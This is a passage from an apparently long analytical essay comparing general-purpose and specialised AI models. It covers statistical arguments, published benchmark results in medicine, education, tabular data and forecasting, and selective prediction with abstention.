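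However, this limit applies only to how accurately the training data show the model's average error over the tasks. Even when that average is measured accurately, a shared model can be badly wrong about one task.

A simple example shows when pooling helps. Suppose 25 clinics each want to know their patients' average recovery time, and recovery times vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 days. Each clinic can use its own records or the average over all 25 clinics. The table gives the typical error in days for a clinic whose true average differs from the group's by one day or by three.

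| Patients per clinic | Estimate from | Clinic differs by 1 day | Clinic differs by 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Own records | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | All clinics | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 400 | Own records | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | All clinics | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Pooling helps a typical clinic with few patients, but it hurts an unusual clinic, and it hurts even the typical one once each clinic has 400 patients. So the argument for pooling is strongest for rare diseases, new products and other tasks with little data, provided that the tasks they are pooled with are similar.

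Statisticians often compromise by moving each clinic's own estimate part of the way towards the group average. This can reduce the total error over all the clinics while worsening the estimate for an unusual clinic. Ma and colleagues cite the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir, who compares this effect to foundation models that do well on average over many datasets but poorly on some.

### Claims that are easier to refute

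He and colleagues prefer broad hypotheses partly because of the philosopher Karl Popper's view that good theories take risks. A hypothesis that makes predictions about more situations gives people more chances to prove it wrong. If it passes those tests, they have more reason to trust it than a hypothesis that can't be tested as severely.

The same reasoning applies to claims about AI models. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a model works at every hospital and that it works at only half of them. A model that works at only half would pass at five randomly chosen hospitals one time in 32, so five passes raise the probability that the model works everywhere from 50% to about 97%. Five more tests at the developer's own hospital would have barely moved the probability from 50%, because a model that relies on that hospital's scanner would pass all of them.

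A broad claim is never more probable than a narrow claim that follows from it. If a model works at every hospital in England, it works at every hospital in London, so the claim about London is at least as likely to be true. A London buyer who already has good evidence from London gains little from the wider claim. A wide scope also provides no evidence until people run the tests it makes possible. A language model that accepts any text can be tested in an enormous number of ways, but its wide range of possible uses doesn't show that it works in any of them.

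The developer also has to set the standard of success in advance. A developer who retrains the model or lowers the required accuracy after each failure is making a new claim each time, and the tests passed earlier don't automatically count towards it.

### Not knowing where a method will be used

Developers often have to build a method before they know what people will use it for, and a broad method is less likely to fail when put to a use they didn't foresee. Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with engineers who build robots to play sports. One engineer optimises a robot for handball, badminton and polo together. Another decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and their robot excels at those two but fails at polo.

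The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first engineer knew that polo was on the list. If neither engineer had known, the first robot might have failed at polo as well. In that case, breadth offers some protection against tasks nobody foresaw, but it also has drawbacks.

Suppose a specialised robot scores 90 at handball and badminton but 20 at polo, while a broad robot scores 75 at all three. If p is the chance that the next match is polo, the specialised robot's expected score is 90 − 70p, which is higher than the broad robot's when p is below about 21%. A buyer who can't tolerate a score of 20 might still choose the broad robot at a much lower p, for the same reason that people insure their houses against unlikely fires.

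The value of preparing a robot for tasks it may never be given also depends on how quickly a specialised robot can learn a new one. If an engineer can retrain the specialised robot for polo in an afternoon, there is little reason to accept years of lower scores at handball and badminton in case somebody asks for polo.

### Finite resources and fast adaptation

That last point is central to the case for narrowness. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that the field should stop pursuing general intelligence and judge systems by how fast they learn new skills. One of the group is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Their case for specialisation rests on three premises:

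1. By the No Free Lunch theorems, an algorithm does well on some problems only because it suits them.
2. Energy, memory and time are finite, so a system that spreads them over endlessly many tasks has almost nothing left for each.
3. Tasks can interfere with one another when one model learns them all.

They conclude that the best system for any particular task will be one that specializes in it. Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and owes much of its accuracy to a design and training procedure made for that task.

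The first two premises rule out a system that does everything. But a system's scope can lie between one task and infinitely many, and a thousand useful tasks may have a lot in common.

The argument from finite resources can even support breadth when tasks overlap. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computation for ten tasks, all of which need the same 60 units of groundwork. Ten separate models with 100 units each must repeat the groundwork, leaving 40 units for each task. One shared model does the groundwork once and has 94 units left for each task. Separate models do better only if the tasks overlap less than this or interfere with one another enough to cancel the gain. A buyer who cares about just one of the ten tasks would still do best to use all 1,000 units on it.

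Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by sending each request to a different part of the network. This makes their claim hard to refute, since they could describe any successful broad model as a collection of specialists. The internal arrangement also matters little to a hospital that buys such a model, because the hospital gets one model with a wide scope either way.

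Goldfeder and colleagues call their proposed goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They prefer this to existing definitions partly because speed of learning is measurable, whereas a goal defined by performance requires an ever-growing list of tests. But measuring speed also requires a list of tasks, and a standard for when a system has learned one. If one system reaches 80% accuracy in an hour and then stops improving, and another takes ten hours to reach 95%, the first is faster when the standard is 80% but never meets a standard of 90%. They also leave open what makes a task useful, so they face the same problem of weighting tasks as anyone who measures breadth.

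### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

LeCun had already made part of this case on a podcast in December 2025. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves, and he gave chess as an example of something they are bad at. Goldfeder and colleagues develop the point using Magnus Carlsen, by most accounts the strongest human player in history, who plays far worse than a program that isn't especially difficult to write.

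Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk publicly agreed. In the reply, which The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives at length, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argues that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can. He regards human brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

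Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but nearly all possible problems are the patternless ones in the No Free Lunch average, so the fraction isn't a good measure of what people are missing.

Hassabis's argument also has a weakness, which is that what a system could learn with unlimited resources doesn't show what it will learn with the resources it has. An ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, but it can't read an X-ray until somebody supplies the right program. The two sides are largely answering different questions, since Hassabis is describing what a learning system could come to do and Goldfeder and colleagues are describing how well a finite one performs.

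### One design for every time series

Ma and colleagues go further than Goldfeder and colleagues by rejecting a universal design even before training begins. They argue that no single neural network architecture can forecast all kinds of time series (measurements taken over time, such as daily temperatures or share prices) as well as the best architecture for each kind.

One reason to prefer a narrower scope is that forecasts in different fields need different outside information. A weather forecast depends on terrain and air pressure, while a share price forecast depends on news and traders' orders. A universal architecture usually accepts only the sequence of numbers, because it has no common way to take in the other information. More training can't remove the errors caused by this missing information.

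The other reason is that historical records are short. According to Ma and colleagues, the error of a forecast can't fall faster than 1/√T, where T is the length of time the data cover, so measuring the temperature every second instead of every hour adds little. A forecaster with ten years of records would need at least forty to halve the error. The amount of data also varies between fields. In one large benchmark, traffic and electricity each have nearly 200,000 time points, while four of the ten fields, including shares and healthcare, have at most 2,500. Ma and colleagues therefore want designers to make up for the missing data with knowledge of the field, such as the laws of electrical circuits in a model of a power grid.

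This challenges Sutton more directly than the argument from finite resources does. His first premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but cheaper computation doesn't lengthen the historical record. Some researchers expect that a large enough model, trained on enough series, would learn to recognise each field and switch to the appropriate rules. Ma and colleagues reply that a bigger model can't escape the limit set by T, and that adding fields with contradictory rules may make it worse.

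The limit on its own doesn't favour specialised models, because it applies to them as well. The argument for them depends on how reliable the experts' added knowledge is. Experts on power grids can use the laws of circuits, which are beyond doubt, but nobody has laws that reliable for share prices. Some expert knowledge, such as the fact that many time series repeat every week, is also true in many fields, so a general method could learn it from one field and use it in another.

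Ma and colleagues also respond to people who care about average performance over many datasets and don't mind if an expert can do better on one of them. They agree that strong general baselines are valuable and that generalisability is a legitimate scientific goal, but they doubt that current averages measure it. They cite a study of eight general forecasting networks in which nearly every one could rank best on average if the experimental settings were chosen to suit it. A better average is therefore of little help to a forecaster choosing a network.

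Wanting a high average can still make sense, even though that is a good objection to the rankings. A retailer with 10,000 products can't hire an expert to model the sales of each one, so it makes sense to choose the method with the lowest total error. A power company that forecasts a single grid can afford the expert and has no use for a method's average performance.

### Accuracy, generality and simplicity

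Hasan and colleagues offer a more general account of why breadth might reduce accuracy, drawing on an idea about scientific theories. The psychologist Warren Thorngate argued in 1976 that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at once. The ecologist Richard Levins had described a similar trade-off in 1966, and the philosopher Thomas Kuhn noted that one theory may be more accurate while its rival has a wider scope.

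They express the trade-off as

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β,

where S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and α and β set the shape of the curve. For illustration, let α = 2 and β = 1. At a simplicity of 0.5, A² + G² must equal 0.5. A model with a generality of 0.1 can then have an accuracy of 0.7, but a model with a generality of 0.5 can have an accuracy of only 0.5. If simplicity falls to 0, A² + G² can rise to 1, which allows a generality of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8. That model is both broader and more accurate than either of the simpler ones.

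Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with three language models. BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained mainly on financial text, was more accurate than the general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks but less effective on other tasks. GPT-4 then outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks while remaining general-purpose. Hasan and colleagues explain that GPT-4 had more parameters, more varied data and more training computation, and that its chat interface hid this complexity from users.

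One worry is that this account can be made to fit any result. If a new model is both broader and more accurate, one can say that its hidden complexity must have increased. Hasan and colleagues define complexity as the total effort needed to create, understand, deploy and maintain a model, which is hard to measure. A fairer test would hold something measurable constant, such as parameter count or training computation, and check whether broader models are less accurate. Even then, a better training algorithm could improve both breadth and accuracy without adding parameters.

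If the trade-off does hold at a fixed level of complexity, it is a reason to prefer a narrower scope only for people who can't use a more complex model. A model that has to run on a phone or inside a pacemaker may have to give up breadth to be accurate enough. A company with a large data centre can pay for the extra complexity needed to get both, at least up to a point. Sutton's concession about constant computation leads to the same conclusion, although he starts from the history of AI and Hasan and colleagues start from the philosophy of science.

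### General algorithms that produce specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with the Bitter Lesson, but they distinguish knowledge of a field from concentration on it. They argue that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world, and such a method could still produce a narrow model. AlphaZero fits both views, since a single algorithm learned each of three games without expert knowledge of any of them.

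Ma and colleagues also recommend seeking generality above the level of the forecasting network, in systems that choose a specialized method for each new series. In one version, a language model examines the data and picks a forecasting method from a library, but doesn't make the forecast itself. In another, a selection model learns from many past datasets how a series' statistical properties affect the performance of hundreds of forecasting methods, then recommends one for a new series. Experts can still build knowledge of their field into the individual methods, though Sutton would probably regard the advantage this gives as temporary.

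The remaining dispute is about how broad the trained model should be. Sutton's lesson doesn't settle whether a hospital should use one broad model for all its departments or have a general algorithm train a separate model for each, as in the study of three German hospitals. A system that selects among specialized methods doesn't remove the problem of scope either. Its selector learned from earlier series which method suits which kind of data, so if a new series is unlike all of them, it may choose the wrong method with high confidence.

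## Do general-purpose systems beat specialised ones in practice?

General-purpose language models now outperform many systems built for one field, including some medical and educational ones. Specialised systems still do better in some cases, mainly where the field's data are very unlike web text or the buyer needs a small model. Most published comparisons are between finished products that differ in size, age and design as well as scope, so the winner may well be the better purchase for reasons other than its scope.

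### Three general models against two clinical tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions using language models and medical literature that they look up before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that three general-purpose models did better than either tool. They published an expanded test with newer models in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

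The published test has three parts. The first is 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second is 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with criteria for scoring the replies. The third is 100 real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT. Three clinicians from a group of twelve scored each answer to these queries from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had produced it. The scores for the first two parts come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the clinicians' scores come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

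| System | MedQA | HealthBench (0–100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, a gap too small to mean anything. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but HealthBench is the weakest part of the evidence. OpenAI built it, an OpenAI model came first, and another OpenAI model was the only grader in the original version of the study. After a referee objected, the researchers replaced that grader with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models being tested. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so any of the systems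 may have trained on the questions.

The real queries avoid these problems. They had never been public, and the researchers added them because the same referee had complained that no human had judged the answers blind. All twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed far less about individual answers (between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although their scores rarely differed by more than one point. Averaging over 100 queries can still separate two systems despite this much noise in single scores.

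The clinicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, and the researchers conclude that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined 1–3%. A refusal doesn't help a doctor, but if UpToDate mostly declines questions it would have got wrong, its average score understates its safety.

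The referee's other main objection was that the researchers had tested the systems under different conditions. They sent questions to the general models through a programming interface, with web search switched on. The clinical tools had no such interface, so the researchers typed every question into a web page, where hidden instructions and length limits may have affected the answers. They also collected some of the clinical tools' answers in autumn 2025, but all of the general models' answers in February 2026.

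### Whose questions?

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. The company complained that the general models had been trained on the test questions. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, says that the team disclosed its relevant interests and stands by the results.

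Training on the test questions can't explain the result on the hospital's private queries. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, raises the better objection that rating whole answers favours general models because they are more fluent. Ghassemi still found the real queries the most convincing part of the paper.

Three days after publication, OpenEvidence approached a different group of researchers, who posted the opposite result less than two weeks later. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that doctors judged answers to more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users and rated OpenEvidence above three general models on all five measures, including accuracy. The company supplied the questions and, Spichak notes, paid the doctors.

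Both results may be correct. Each study drew its questions from people who had already chosen one of the products. The NYU clinicians typed short questions into a version of GPT, while OpenEvidence's users wrote much longer ones. Doctors learn which questions a tool answers well and ask it those, so each sample probably suited the product it came from. This is the problem of weighting environments again. A hospital should ask which set of questions is more like those its own doctors would type.

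In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based their questions on 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, rather than on material from either product. They made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. A system makes a severe error if it recommends a very harmful action or leaves out a vital one, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Palmer reports that in the July 2026 version, four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, and the general models made them in 8.9–24.6%. A system that advised doing nothing in every case would have made them in 37%.

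Part of the clinical tools' lead comes from how they answer by default. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical tools slightly worse, which would make sense if the tools were already listing everything relevant. But the clinical tools stayed ahead of the four best general models under every prompt and were less affected by irrelevant changes to a case.

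The NOHARM results also cast some doubt on the NYU study's method. Whenever Wu and colleagues tested a clinical product both by hand and through a programming interface, it scored lower by hand, though the two tests were run at different times. If the same was true at NYU, the scores for OpenEvidence and UpToDate there are too low. However, the four companies in NOHARM chose to take part after the researchers had shown companies their results from an earlier round, and UpToDate is not among the four.

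None of these studies isolates the effect of breadth. A clinical tool combines a language model with medical search and any tuning the company has done, and the companies don't publish the details. So the NYU study compared general models that could search the web with language models that search medical literature. OpenEvidence could have lost just because its underlying model was older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, if that was the case.

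### Education-specialised models

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general-purpose models with two that had been trained further for education, InnoSpark-235B and a safety-tuned version of it. The benchmark has four parts, each scored from 0 to 100. General ability includes school subjects and competition mathematics. Safety includes refusing harmful requests. Basic teaching covers explaining a concept, planning a lesson, writing questions and tutoring a simulated student. Educational judgement covers giving the best response to a classroom situation and producing material such as feedback on a pupil's work. The table shows three of the general models and both specialised ones.

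| Model | General ability | Safety | Basic teaching | Educational judgement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.4 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 75.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 75.1 | 83.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 68.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 | 76.4 |

The specialised models came last overall, but much of their deficit comes from competition mathematics, which few teachers need. On basic teaching, they beat two of the seven general models. If we average only the two teaching parts, InnoSpark-235B scores 76.7, just behind GLM-5.1 at 77.1 and well behind Gemini at 85.0. So the education training didn't produce a better teacher than the best general models, though the specialised models were closer to the general ones on teaching than they were overall.

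Those averages rest on weak evidence. The basic teaching part has only 45 items, and another language model did the scoring. On many of the multiple-choice questions about judgement, all the models picked the same "wrong" answer. Jiang and colleagues see this as a shared blind spot, in which models choose a pleasant teaching style over the stated goal. But when nine models from different companies agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the key should be rechecked, even if experts have already reviewed it.

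ELBench also doesn't include the general model that InnoSpark's developers started from. The education training helped a lot if that model would have scored 80 on basic teaching, but did harm if it would have scored 90. ELBench does show that a school choosing in 2026 would probably have done better with a leading general model. Three of the ELBench researchers also worked on the paper they cite for InnoSpark, so they had no obvious motive to make InnoSpark look bad.

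### Small agents that learn one application

A fairer test of specialisation compares the same model before and after it is specialised. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, did this with computer-use agents, which complete tasks by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. They specialised EvoCUA-8B, a small agent with 8 billion parameters, for eight applications, one at a time.

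Their procedure begins with a few example tasks in an application such as a spreadsheet program. The small agent and a stronger "teacher" agent both attempt them, and an automatic checker decides which succeeded. A language model summarises the small agent's mistakes on tasks that only the teacher completed, then writes new tasks aimed at those weaknesses. After several rounds, the small agent trains on the steps where its actions differed from the teacher's. This training adds a small set of new parameters for each application and leaves the original ones unchanged, so a user can keep one agent and switch between the eight sets.

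The table shows success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software.

| Application | EvoCUA-8B | EvoCUA-8B, specialised | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 66.2% | 82.1% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 65.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| VS Code (programming) | 51.3% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 91.3% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 28.1% | 41.1% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
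| Average of eight applications | 50.7% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 79.5% |

Specialisation improved the agent in all eight applications, and its average score came within two points of that of its teacher, a model with four times as many parameters. But the specialised agent beat both large general models only in GIMP, and it remained far behind in spreadsheets. OSWorld has only 26 GIMP tasks, so the agent's lead over Kimi in GIMP is about two tasks.

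The choice of training tasks mattered a great deal. The success rate of a second small agent, OpenCUA-7B, fell from 11.9% to 9.9% when the researchers trained it on spreadsheet tasks aimed at EvoCUA's weaknesses, but rose to 19.2% when the tasks were aimed at its own. Training on data from the right field is therefore not enough to make a good specialist, which may partly explain why some medical and educational models disappoint.

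### Tables of numbers

Until recently, the standard way to make predictions from a table, such as a list of patients and their test results, was to train a set of decision trees on that table. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular algorithms for this. They work on almost any table, but the user has to train a new model for each one. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables. Its developers trained it once, on a huge number of other tables, and a user can give it a new table and get predictions without further training. Comparing TabPFN with the tree-based models shows whether one broad model can replace many narrow ones.

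*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares both approaches on eight health datasets. Version 3 of TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and breast cancer (0.995 to 0.988). XGBoost scored higher on MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759), two large collections of intensive-care records. The leads on heart disease and diabetes are within the variation between runs, while those on the intensive-care records are well outside it. This pattern roughly fits the argument for pooling, since other tables help most when the new one is small.

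A broad model might still be worth having if its performance held up better when conditions changed. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three datasets. For instance, they gave the models data on voters from most of the United States and tested them on voters from the South. Average AUC fell under all three shifts, by between 0.003 and 0.060. The models that did best under the original conditions also tended to do best under the new ones, so none was especially resistant to the shift.

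Loza and colleagues did not run XGBoost or any other tree-based method, so their results can't show whether a specialised method would have been more or less robust. One of their three comparisons is also very noisy, because its test set under the original conditions has only 278 people, giving its AUC a standard error of about 0.03. Their finding that pretraining on real data adds no robustness is weaker still, because they class one model, TabFM, as trained on real tables but elsewhere describe its training data as synthetic.

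Adapting a broad model to a particular population can help, but doesn't always. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adjusts TabPFN to improve its score for the group it serves worst. Averaged over data from three American states, that group's score rose from 66.8 to 71.1, and the overall score barely changed. In Massachusetts, though, the worst-served group's score fell from 77.0 to 70.9.

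### Forecasts

Ma and colleagues argue that no single design can forecast everything well, and they cite the winners of forecasting competitions as evidence. The winner of a stock-trading contest with 3,225 teams combined hand-made features with three standard kinds of model. The winner of another contest, with 4,085 teams, combined simple networks with decision trees. Neither winner used a network designed for time series in general. But both contests took place before the current pretrained forecasters existed, which have learned from thousands of series and can forecast a new one without training on it.

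The best general-purpose forecasting models now beat models tuned for the task on public benchmarks, according to *t0* (2026). The paper's own model also weakens one of Ma and colleagues' main objections, that a universal design has no common way to take in outside information. The model accepts other series alongside the one it is forecasting, including some whose future values are already known, and its largest leads are on tasks that supply them. It still cannot take in other kinds of information, such as a news report or a map.

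Public benchmarks may overlap with the data these models trained on, so *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) used recently collected data on Polish electricity use and on traffic at a Romanian junction, as well as an American share index. For electricity use over the next 12 hours, the best pretrained models had an error of about 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA, a classical statistical method. Pretraining on other series can't help much when the new one has almost no pattern to find. For the share index one day ahead, the best pretrained model had an error of 0.80%, compared with 0.79% for a rule that assumes tomorrow's price will be close to today's.

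The specialised models in this test were weak. ARIMA did slightly worse on electricity than predicting the recent average, so the researchers' version probably wasn't using the daily cycle. Their one trained network had a single small layer and was trained only on the data just before each forecast. An electricity company would use a much stronger model. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which tests forecasters on fresh data, also finds that pretrained models beat classical methods, but it doesn't compare them with the best model an expert could build either.

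Besides measuring accuracy, Michael and colleagues tested whether each model could give a range that contained the true value 80% of the time. For traffic half an hour ahead, about 93% of the true values fell outside the range given by TimesFM, one of the more accurate pretrained models. The small trained network was almost as bad, but the ranges from two other pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, were close to correct.

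The two approaches can be combined. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) found that further training on the target data consistently made general forecasting models more accurate. The resulting specialised model needed much less target data than one trained from scratch.

### Proteins and mathematics

AlphaFold is the clearest success for specialisation. In 2020 it won a blind contest in predicting the shapes of proteins by a wide margin, and its best predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its designers built knowledge of proteins into the network. It compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two parts that change together over evolution are often in contact, and it represents the result as a three-dimensional structure. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory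 over half a century. A general language model gets little practice in turning a protein's sequence into coordinates, even though it has read a great deal about proteins.

In mathematics, too, specialised systems did well first, but a general-purpose model later did better. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, reached gold-medal standard in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training on mathematical problems and a collection of good solutions, so it is fairer to call it a general model prepared for mathematics than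 one that happened to be good at it. The simple theorem prover described in *h1* fits the same pattern.

### One learning algorithm for many tasks

Learning algorithms can be specialised too. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually had to retune an algorithm's settings for each new kind of task. Danijar Hafner and colleagues addressed that problem with DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model by predicting the results of possible actions. With one fixed configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

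As with MuZero, each task had its own training run. A fixed configuration can still reflect the benchmarks its designers had in mind. To address this, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, also writing in *Nature* in 2025, had a computer discover a learning rule by trying out candidates on one collection of environments, then tested the rule on others. The rule beat existing ones on the Atari games used to develop it, and it outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in its discovery. A rule discovered on a more varied set of environments performed even better.

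These results strongly support Sutton's Bitter Lesson, but all the environments were simulations that provide a clear reward and can run millions of times.

### Why specialists win in some fields and lose in others

One difference between these fields is whether their knowledge is already in the general models' training data. Medical exams, clinical guidelines and lesson plans are widely available on the web, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model may absorb most of what a specialised education model was meant to add. Intensive-care records, however, are mostly private, and protein structures are public but require a purpose-built network to exploit. A hospital thinking of training its own model should therefore consider what data it has that isn't on the web.

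Jiang and colleagues argue that specialisation has brought the most lasting gains where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the least lasting where nobody agrees on what a good answer is, as in educational judgement. The first half of this seems doubtful. Exact feedback of this kind makes training more effective, but the developers of general models can use it too, and in mathematics they did. The small computer-use agents also had a checker and improved a great deal, yet the large general models stayed ahead on average. Exact feedback gives a specialist a lasting advantage only if others can't get it or don't use it.

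Specialised systems have a more dependable advantage in cost. MedGemma is a version of Google's small Gemma 3 model with extra medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that it beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images, while losing only a little general ability compared with Gemma 3 models of the same size. Its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. If a hospital has a million images a year and the large model costs 10 cents per image, it would pay €100,000 for the large model or €200 for the small one. If each error costs €50, the large model is worth the extra money only if it avoids about 2,000 errors a year, or two per thousand images. A hospital with only a thousand images would save less than €100 by choosing the small model, so it should probably buy whichever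 is more accurate.

The last difference is how fast general models improve. In 2025, experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model specialised for gut diseases, an average score of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. The 2,240 ratings covered only ten invented cases, and the general models tested are now several generations old. Jiang and colleagues say that general models caught up with the specialised education models within months, through ordinary updates. If a specialised model had an error rate of 10% and a general model had an error rate of 15% that halved every year, the general model would catch up in about seven months, which may be less time than a hospital needs to approve the specialised model.

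That calculation assumes that the specialised system does not improve. Its developers can also move to a newer base model and repeat the adaptation, if they have kept their data and tests and the training is cheap. OpenEvidence seems to be keeping pace in a similar way. TechTarget reports that a newer OpenEvidence model led on NOHARM and answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, compared with 99.7% for Claude Fable 5. The MedQA difference is two questions, so that test can no longer help anyone choose between them.

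## Why can covering more situations make a method less reliable?

A method is reliable if it behaves consistently, robustly and predictably, and does limited harm when it fails. Widening its scope can make it less reliable for four reasons: the added cases may be harder, a guarantee that covers more environments may have to be weaker, different tasks may need different values of the same parameters, and the input may lack information that the answer now depends on. Each of these problems disappears under a different condition.

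### Answering harder cases

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans. It errs on 2% of the 600 clear ones, 10% of the 300 less clear ones and 40% of the 100 poor ones. Its developer can use selective prediction, letting the model decline to answer when an error seems likely. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

| Scans the model answers | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
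|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |
| Clear and less clear | 90% | 42 | 4.7% |
| All | 100% | 82 | 8.2% |

The model is the same in all three rows and makes the same 12 errors on the clear scans. Only the cases it answers have changed. The 8.2% is also little help in deciding whether the model should read the poor scans. It gets 40% of those wrong, so the hospital should compare that figure with the error rate of the doctor who would otherwise read them.

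Selective risk rises only if the added cases are harder than the ones the model already answers, and the model can decline those harder cases if its confidence is a good guide to which ones they are. A model that declined scans at random would have an expected error rate of 8.2% at any coverage, while one that ranked its answers perfectly could answer 918 scans without error. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) attributes the shortfall from perfect ranking to five sources: noise in the cases, a model that is too limited, poor ranking, too little data, and implementation faults or distribution shift. Rescaling the confidence scores, such as by cutting each one by a tenth, doesn't improve the ranking because the scans stay in the same order.

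A confidence score that ranks answers well on one kind of question may also fail on another. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked language models whether their own answers were right and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score. For Qwen-7B, a correct answer got a higher score than a wrong one 88.6% of the time on hard science questions, but 66.7% of the time on questions about common misconceptions. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the figure on the misconception questions was 36.3% with the standard prompt, so declining its lowest-scoring answers would have tended to remove correct ones.

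It is easy to misjudge models that answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only its most confident 5%. They therefore compare models at the same coverage c, where the selective risk is

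r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

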